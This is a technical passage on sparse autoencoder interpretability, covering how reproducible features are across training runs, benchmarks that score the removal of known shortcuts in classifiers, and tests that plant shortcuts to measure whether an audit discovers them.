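Researchers commonly count a feature as shared if the cosine is at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees). Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close, but a match doesn't guarantee the same meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how similar the descriptions of matched features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

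### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule: they matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared about 30% of their features. Two with 32,768 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. The overlap fell as the dictionary became wider or more features were active at once, and rose with longer training.

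A feature without a close match can still be meaningful. A feature in one of two Pythia dictionaries responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted with 86.5% accuracy when it fired. The feature it was matched with in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor who had only the second dictionary might never have found a feature for these citations.

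Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. With just over 60 features active, 0.3% of the L1 SAE's features almost never reappeared in other runs, compared with 9.8% of the TopK SAE's. But the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M. TopK SAEs were among the most consistent designs, with an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched features. For each design, they chose the settings that gave the highest average. Their L1 dictionary also had more features that rarely fired, which lowered its score. An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that two runs share 80% of their features, so the studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

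### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

An average over the dictionary doesn't show which features an auditor can expect to find again. To measure this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. They took one dictionary as the reference and calculated a reappearance rate for each of its features:

reappearance rate = (other dictionaries with a feature at cosine ≥ 0.7) / 95

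The mean was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fall between these two cut-offs, although the paper describes relatively few features as lying in the middle.

Among dictionaries of the same width, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a later layer of Gemma 2 2B to 22% in an early layer of GPT-2. It was 47% in one Pythia dictionary with 65,536 features.

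Unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones and were more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features. Stable features more often responded to phrases or broader groups of related words.

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed random sets of features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones are less active. Removing the unstable features had little effect on explained variance or on GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

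As a control, SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable across different seeds, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal a problem that doesn't show up in interpretability scores.

### Different features in the same plane

A feature can fail to reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed, even if the new dictionary represents the same information. This happens when several sets of directions describe the activations equally well, which researchers call basis ambiguity.

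Suppose a skin-lesion classifier represents the hue of a coloured patch as a direction in a plane, arranged like a colour wheel. Two seeds could lead to these dictionaries:

| First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|
| red (1, 0) | yellow (0.5, 0.87) |
| green (−0.5, 0.87) | cyan (−1, 0) |
| blue (−0.5, −0.87) | magenta (0.5, −0.87) |

Either dictionary can reconstruct any hue exactly with at most two active features. If all hues are equally common, the two dictionaries also have the same average loss, so the starting weights determine which one a training run produces. The highest cosine similarity between features from the two dictionaries is 0.5, which is too low to count as a match under the usual rule, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

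Suppose a red patch has activation (2, 0) and the classifier adds the first number to its "benign" score. An auditor with the first dictionary sees a red feature contributing 2. An auditor with the second dictionary sees yellow and magenta features contributing 1 each, and could easily miss that the patch is red. Ablating only the yellow feature would leave half of the patch's effect on the score.

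Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations built from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 directions in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the subspace they spanned was much more similar across runs than expected by chance.

In GPT-2, the researchers found a subspace that fitted one dictionary's unstable features and fitted those of other dictionaries almost as well. But the subspace is large. By their measure, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable features. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain 59% of a random direction's squared length on average, so some of this fit would be expected by chance. The researchers say that basis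 ambiguity may not explain every unstable feature.

### Good reconstruction comes before reproducible features

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) examined how much training data an SAE needs by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features in the Gemma-2-2B SAEs that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

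| Training tokens | BatchTopK (%) | L1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

Reconstruction needed far less data. The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 below their references, on a scale where 1 means the language model predicts as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation. A small specialised SAE, like the clinical ones trained on about 50 million tokens, could therefore reconstruct well and still contain many features that a longer run would not reproduce.

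The study compares each SAE with a longer run, not two full-length runs, so it doesn't show how much overlap is achievable. The runs may also have started from the same weights, since two of the paper's three example pairs have the same feature number in both dictionaries. If so, auditors using different seeds would probably share even fewer features.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case: in runs with limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries. More training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

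### Two auditors with different lists

Two careful auditors could therefore examine the same classifier with equally good SAEs and report different features. If only one of them lists a ruler feature, its absence from the other's list is not evidence against the finding. The first auditor can test the finding without either dictionary by adding rulers to images or removing them.

Unstable features are also worth checking, even though they matter little to language modelling on average, because a classifier may rely on them. Suppose the title "Mrs" makes up one token in 1,000 of general text, and removing its feature raises the loss by 0.5 wherever it fires. The average loss rises by only 0.0005. But if the title appears in most biographies of nurses and in none of professors, a classifier could base most of its "nurse" decisions on it. Many unstable features represent spelling patterns or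 parts of names, which are plausible shortcuts for a text classifier. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test the effect of unstable features on such a classifier.

Comparing subspaces may be more reliable than comparing single features. In the colour example, both auditors would find that the plane contributes 2 to the red patch's score, and both could remove that contribution by projecting out the plane. This would also remove any legitimate evidence in the plane, such as redness of the lesion itself. In a real model, the auditor would first have to find small groups of related features, because a 450-dimensional subspace is too large to name or to remove safely.

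### How much repetition helps

An auditor can also train several dictionaries and read the features from all of them. If each dictionary has a probability p of containing a feature for a given shortcut, and the runs are independent, then:

probability that all n dictionaries miss it = (1 − p)ⁿ

| p | One misses | Five all miss | Twenty all miss | Dictionaries for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
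| 0.75 | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 3 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 17% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 77% | 36% | 59 |

Repetition works well for a shortcut that training often finds, but five dictionaries are not much better than one when p is 0.05.

The auditor doesn't know p for an unknown shortcut, and using the average p instead can make the chance of missing it look much too low. If p is 0.6 for half of all shortcuts and 0 for the other half, the average is 0.3. Five dictionaries would miss a randomly chosen shortcut about 50% of the time, but a calculation using the average would give 17%.

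Changing the seed leaves the width, data and loss the same, so a property too rare to be worth a feature in one run will usually be too rare in the others. In a TopK SAE that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matched features in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Engels and colleagues found that even SAEs of different widths reconstruct many of the same tokens badly.

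Paulo and Belrose's results show that the independence assumption can be far from true. They trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, and any two shared about 42% of their features. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would appear in only one dictionary, but about 35% did. An auditor who can train several SAEs would probably learn more by also varying their width, design and training data than by changing only the seed.

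A reappearance rate also doesn't account for properties that no dictionary found, because the calculation starts from a feature in at least one of them. Every run could produce the same features, and all the dictionaries could still lack a feature for the same shortcut. For example, Song and colleagues used SAEs with only 80 features on artificial data containing 800 true directions. Matched features in different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.60, although each dictionary lacked separate features for at least 720 of the directions.

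### Pooling several dictionaries

Simply combining dictionaries can make a shortcut harder to remove. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, pooled eight SAEs for Pythia-70M by averaging their reconstructions. They then ablated the 20 features most related to gender and retrained a classifier on biographies of professors and nurses. They measured what share of the accuracy gap the ablation closed between the biased classifier and the oracle.

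The pool closed 2.1% of the gap, compared with 4.7% for one SAE with the same total number of features. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the pool contained more than 20 similar gender features, so some remained active. If all eight SAEs have the same gender feature, ablating one copy removes only an eighth of its contribution to the average.

They got a better result, 6.6%, by training the SAEs one after another, each on the residual left by the previous ones. Once one SAE reconstructs a property well, learning it again barely reduces a later SAE's error, so training pushes the later one toward other properties. The improvement over the single large SAE is small and the confidence intervals overlap, but the average was also higher for the other three pairs of occupations they tested.

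Gerasimov and colleagues instead removed near-duplicates from their pool, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained an SAE built from them. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. On a standard test of removing known shortcuts, it scored 0.258 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.269.

That selection makes the list more reproducible, but it could discard the only feature that represents a rare shortcut. An auditor searching for unknown shortcuts could instead keep every distinct feature in the pool and rank them by their effect on the classifier, so that a feature found in just one run still gets tested.

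## Measuring whether a dictionary exposes shortcuts

Width, design, training data and seed all affect which features a dictionary contains, so an auditor needs a way to compare dictionaries. *SAEBench*, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, includes two that measure how cleanly someone can remove a known property with an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues developed both from SHIFT, the procedure that removed gender from the classifier of professors and nurses.

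### Scoring the removal of a known shortcut

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) replaces SHIFT's human reader with labels for the shortcut. For professors and nurses, it has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict profession, using only male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a second linear classifier to predict gender.
3. Score each feature by its contribution to the gender prediction, and ablate the n features with the largest scores.
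4. Measure the first classifier's accuracy on profession before and after the ablation, on a balanced set.
5. Train an oracle to predict profession from balanced data, and measure its accuracy too.

With w for the weights of the gender classifier, the score in step 3 is:

I_i = (v_i · w) × (mean of f_i for one gender − mean of f_i for the other)

The first factor is the effect of the feature's direction on the gender prediction, and the second is how much more strongly the feature fires for one gender. The final result is the accuracy gained by ablation, divided by the gain that an unbiased classifier would bring:

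SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

A score of 0 means ablation didn't help, and 1 means it worked as well as training on balanced data. SHIFT's results before retraining give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Deleting the gendered words from the biographies, without any SAE, would score 0.79 on the same layer.

*SAEBench* averages the score over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the product pairs, the shortcut is whether the review is positive. It repeats the test with n from 5 to 500 and emphasises n = 20, since a person could still read that many features. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. A fixed n is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but most designs also did worse at other values of n. Feature splitting is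 a likely reason for the lower scores.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) doesn't need a shortcut. It starts from several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and trains a linear probe for each. For every class i, it ablates the features that contribute most to that class's probe, then measures the accuracy of all the probes. Let A_j be the original accuracy of probe j, and A_ij its accuracy after ablating the features for class i:

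TPP = mean of (A_j − A_ij) where i = j, minus mean of (A_j − A_ij) where i ≠ j

The published formula has the opposite sign, although the published scores are positive. Suppose ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 75% and the other probes' accuracy from 95% to 93%. The contribution to the score is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. A high score means the SAE represents related classes with separate sets of features.

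### Why SCR doesn't test discovery

SCR uses labels for the shortcut to build the biased training set, choose the features and measure the result, so nobody has to notice the shortcut, name a feature or decide whether it is legitimate. Every classifier in the test has a shortcut, so SCR can't show how often an auditor would report one in a classifier that has none. Karvonen and colleagues tested a version in which a language model filtered the features by relevance, but they still gave the model the names of the two concepts. This version's scores correlated at 0.81 with those of the unfiltered version.

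A score may be low because part of the shortcut lies in the residual, which SCR, like SHIFT, leaves in place. The shortcut may also be split over more than n features, or share features with the intended property.

Raising n can help distinguish these causes. For one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 features, the score was 0.17 with 10 features ablated, 0.35 with 50, and still 0.35 with 500. Ten features were evidently too few. The plateau suggests that the rest of the shortcut was in the residual, or in features that the classifier also needed for the intended property.

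### An audit of the benchmark

Those scores come from an audit of the benchmark. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first repeated the tests on the same dictionary with five random seeds. For SCR with 10 features, he estimates that two dictionaries' scores must differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable from a single run of each. TPP was noisier. With 50 features, the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

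Chanin then tracked four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B over 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 50 or more features ablated, SCR and TPP fell during training for all four. With 10 features ablated, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues found that scores rise with training, and that SAEs reach about 85% of their final SCR score within 20 million tokens. Chanin's falling scores are compatible with this, because he calculated his trends only after the first 100 million tokens. He concludes that the falling scores would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. That goes too far, at least for 10 features, since an SAE with random weights scored about zero in his audit. The falling scores could also reflect a real change in the SAE. If further training splits a gender feature into narrower ones, ablating 10 features removes less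 of the shortcut than before.

That defence is harder to make on artificial data, because the correct dictionary is known. Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the collection of 16,384 known directions he had built with Garriga-Alonso, to train 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each. For SCR, he chose pairs of directions, one as the intended property and the other as the shortcut, and trained the biased classifier on activations containing both or neither.

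He also built a perfect dictionary for comparison. Its features exactly match the first 4,096 true directions, which are generally the most frequent, and have the correct strengths. With 10 features ablated, this dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The table shows how well each test ranked the trained SAEs. The correlation is 1 if the test ranks them in order of true quality and −1 if it ranks them in reverse. Chanin measured true quality by pairing each SAE feature with a different true direction and averaging the cosine similarities.

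| Features ablated | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

The reversal for SCR may come from ablating too many features. Five hundred is an eighth of the dictionary, far more than a single shortcut should need. In an accurate dictionary, most of those 500 represent other properties, possibly including the one the classifier is supposed to use. The perfect dictionary could have the same problem at n = 10, since one feature may contain the whole shortcut.

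Matching true directions is also an imperfect measure of quality. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes two features in a small SAE that matched true directions with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 but didn't fire on any of 500 samples containing the property. An auditor could not use such features to detect or ablate anything. Chanin therefore also measured whether the features fired at the right times. By this measure, SCR's correlation with quality still fell from +0.41 with 10 features to −0.42 with 500.

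Even the positive result with 10 features may not hold elsewhere. In three altered versions of the artificial data, its correlation with how well the directions matched ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, although each version had only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

SCR does detect one serious defect that other tests miss. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, every feature still fired on the same inputs but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.79, while SCR fell from 0.21 to zero. An auditor who plans to ablate features needs a test that can detect this defect.

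### Why the audit had no missing shortcut

Chanin wanted to include shortcuts outside the dictionary as a control, because a good test should give a low score when an SAE has no feature for the shortcut, however well it represents everything else. He was able to do this for TPP. Worryingly, TPP's correlation with quality was higher for properties outside the dictionary (+0.42 with 10 features and +0.75 with 100) than for properties inside it.

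For SCR, he could not build such a case. The test needs activations with both properties, with only the intended one, with only the shortcut, and with neither. Chanin required at least 100 of each in a sample of 60,000. If two properties occur independently and equally often, each must occur in at least 4% of activations to appear together 100 times:

60,000 × p² ≥ 100, so p ≥ 0.041

The directions beyond the first 4,096 were too rare to meet this requirement, even when he combined two into one property. SCR's results on artificial data therefore cover only shortcuts common enough to fit in the dictionary.

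A later test could avoid this limit, which comes from the sampling. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each activation by adding known directions, so a researcher could make two rare directions occur together as often as necessary. To keep the shortcut outside the dictionary, the researcher would use these activations only for the classifier and leave the SAE's training data unchanged.

### Known shortcuts and ordinary probes

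An auditor with labels for a suspected shortcut may not need an SAE to detect it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with probes trained on the model's original activations across 113 text classification datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe was a linear classifier fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes. The other probes included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

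They asked whether a practitioner would benefit from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its ROC-AUC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no overall improvement when training examples were few or classes were unequal. When some labels were wrong, logistic regression also did better than SAE probes in a direct comparison.

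A feature for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. If a classifier used the phrase as a shortcut, an auditor who ablated this feature would leave the French version of the shortcut in place.

An ordinary probe is therefore the sensible starting point for a known shortcut. But the comparison covers only detection, so it doesn't show which method removes the property best. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ahsan and colleagues, ablating SAE features worked much better than refitting the classifier with only 25 labelled images per group.

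*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that such negative results shouldn't discourage people from using SAEs for discovery. In a probing task the researcher supplies the concept, whereas in discovery the researcher hopes to find it.

A dataset of human and AI-written texts provides some support for this argument. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single SAE feature distinguished the two kinds of text with a ROC-AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They therefore checked the last character of each text and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space.

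They then showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed the same problem. They trained it to separate human from AI texts, ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. The probe needed labels for the task but none for the shortcut, so SAEs are not the only way to find a property that nobody listed in advance. However, the researchers examined the probe after they had already found the pattern using the SAE feature, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have noticed it with the probe alone. They also point out that a probe yields one direction, whereas an SAE can separate several properties that contribute to the same prediction.

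### Planting shortcuts and hiding them from the auditor

To test discovery directly, a tester could create a correlation in a classifier's training data, confirm that the classifier uses it, and ask an auditor who hasn't been told about it to list suspected shortcuts. The tester would count planted shortcuts missing from the list as misses, and listed properties that the classifier doesn't use as false alarms. To measure false alarms properly, the tester should include classifiers trained without the correlation.

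Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran such tests on older explanation methods for image classifiers. These methods highlight influential parts of the input, measure the effect of predefined concepts, or identify influential training examples. They were ineffective at detecting shortcuts the user didn't already know about, especially ones that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. The highlighting methods also raised false alarms for classifiers that didn't use the planted property.

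In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) ran an experiment that could serve as a model for a planted-shortcut test of SAEs, although it doesn't use an SAE. They chose five classes of sound and paired each with another sound that sometimes accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on data with the shortcut and a clean one on data without it. In the applause example, every applause clip in the first dataset also contained laughter, and the second dataset contained no laughter. The clips for the other classes were the same in both datasets.

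They tested each classifier on target clips with and without the accompanying sound. The table gives the difference between the two scores in percentage points, where each score is the average of the accuracy on the target class and the accuracy on all other clips. A positive number means the classifier did better with the sound.

| Target and planted sound | Classifier trained with the sound | Clean classifier | Concept reported for the sound |
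|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 7.5 | −9.8 | Laughter |
| Bird, wind | 17.6 | 8.3 | Continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 13.0 | 0.6 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 26.8 | 0.0 | Speaking |
| Dog, clock | −0.6 | −3.5 | None |

The difference in the second column was statistically significant for the first four pairs, so Bolaños and colleagues counted those shortcuts as learned. The dog classifier apparently didn't learn to use the clock. Without this check, they would have wrongly counted the clock as a shortcut that the audit missed.

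The clean bird classifier, trained without wind, also did 8.3 points better on the clips with wind, so those clips were probably easier for other reasons. If so, the shortcut can explain only about half of the 17.6-point difference. Adding wind to existing clips would avoid this problem, as pasting patches into existing images did for Nauta and colleagues. The numbers are also imprecise, because each class had only 50 test clips.

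To find the shortcuts, Bolaños and colleagues silenced short segments of each clip, measured the effect on the classifier, and kept the most influential tenth. Six audio-language models described these segments. A text model then summarised the descriptions of 30 clips per class as five concepts, and the researchers kept the concepts that at least three of the six audio models agreed on.

The procedure clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", which might lead an auditor to the problem if they listened to the clips. A strict rule would count this as a miss, so the tester should decide how to grade vague answers before seeing them. The researchers also tried 12 combinations of settings and based their main results on one. A stricter test would fix the settings before the auditor sees the classifiers.

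The study didn't count false alarms. For the clean applause classifier, the procedure reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as applause. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to the audio models misidentifying applause. They consider crowd noise a possible shortcut that nobody planted, since 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels, but it could also be a false alarm. Testing this would require adding crowd noise to other clips, or removing it from applause clips, and checking whether the classifier's predictions change.

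### Adapting the test to sparse autoencoders

To test an SAE audit, the tester could keep the same classifiers and replace the search procedure. The auditor would train a dictionary on a classifier's activations, rank the features by their effect on the classifier's output, name the highest-ranked ones, and report those that look illegitimate.

Because the tester has labels for every planted shortcut, this design can also show where the audit failed. If no feature, or small group of features, fires reliably when laughter is present, the failure is in the dictionary. If a laughter feature exists but falls below the auditor's cut-off, the failure is in the ranking. If it ranks highly but the auditor calls it "crowd" or accepts it as a normal part of applause, the failure is in the naming or the judgement. SCR combines dictionary and ranking failures in one number and doesn't test naming or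 judgement.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that a search through thousands of features will find many that correlate with any target by chance. If an auditor tests 16,384 unrelated features at the usual 5% significance level, about 819 will pass. The auditor can reduce the number of false alarms by correcting for multiple tests and retesting promising features on new data. A feature that passes both checks still has to be tested by intervention.

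### A comparison from text

*UNMASK*, which automatically searches for shortcuts that can be written as rules about a text, already includes these safeguards. A language model proposes the rules without access to the labels, and each rule has to pass a statistical test on two separate parts of the data. For the interventions, language models rewrite texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label.

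The researchers applied this to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ten rules passed the statistical tests. The interventions showed that the language model BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model trained more extensively, relied on six. One rule was very strongly associated with the label (odds ratio 10), but neither classifier relied on it.

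The sentiment tests served as a control for false alarms, and the interventions confirmed none of their 13 rules. Words such as "wonderful" correlate with a positive label because they express the sentiment itself, so replacing them with other positive words shouldn't change the classifier's prediction.

The nearest equivalent for misses is a dataset of online comments in which people had labelled mentions of eight demographic groups. *UNMASK* found rules for six of the eight without using those labels, but none for "male" or "female". A simpler search for individual words associated with toxic comments found only insults. These results are weaker evidence than a planted test, because nobody first confirmed that the classifier relied on all eight groups.

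A fair comparison with SAEs would plant some shortcuts that fit a simple rule and others, in topic or style, that don't, then run both methods on the same classifiers. If the SAE found only the shortcuts that simple rules also found, the extra effort of using it would be hard to justify.

### What a perfect score would establish

Suppose an auditor finds all n planted shortcuts. If the true probability of missing one is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

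(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Shortcuts planted, none missed | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The audio experiment had only four learned shortcuts, so the true miss rate could be as high as 53% even if "continuous sound" counts as a success. If it counts as a miss, the rate could be as high as about 75%. *UNMASK* had no false alarms among 13 sentiment rules, but by the same calculation its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

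Independence between trials is a strong assumption. Thirty coloured patches that differ only slightly in shade are close to a single trial. If the auditor uses one dictionary for many shortcuts, a flaw in that dictionary can also cause many misses. A tester should therefore vary the type of shortcut and train separate classifiers and dictionaries.

The limit also applies only to shortcuts like those planted. Suppose an SAE audit finds every shortcut that occurs in at least 1% of the training data and misses all rarer ones. A tester who plants 300 common shortcuts would see no misses and report a miss rate of at most 1%. If half of the shortcuts in real classifiers are rare, the actual miss rate would be 50%. The tester could expose this problem by planting shortcuts at several frequencies and reporting a separate limit for each.

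Other differences are harder to cover, because someone has to think of a shortcut before planting it. The tester could rely less on personal choice by drawing properties at random from a large collection, such as all the sound labels in an audio archive, but even that collection would contain only properties that people had thought to label.
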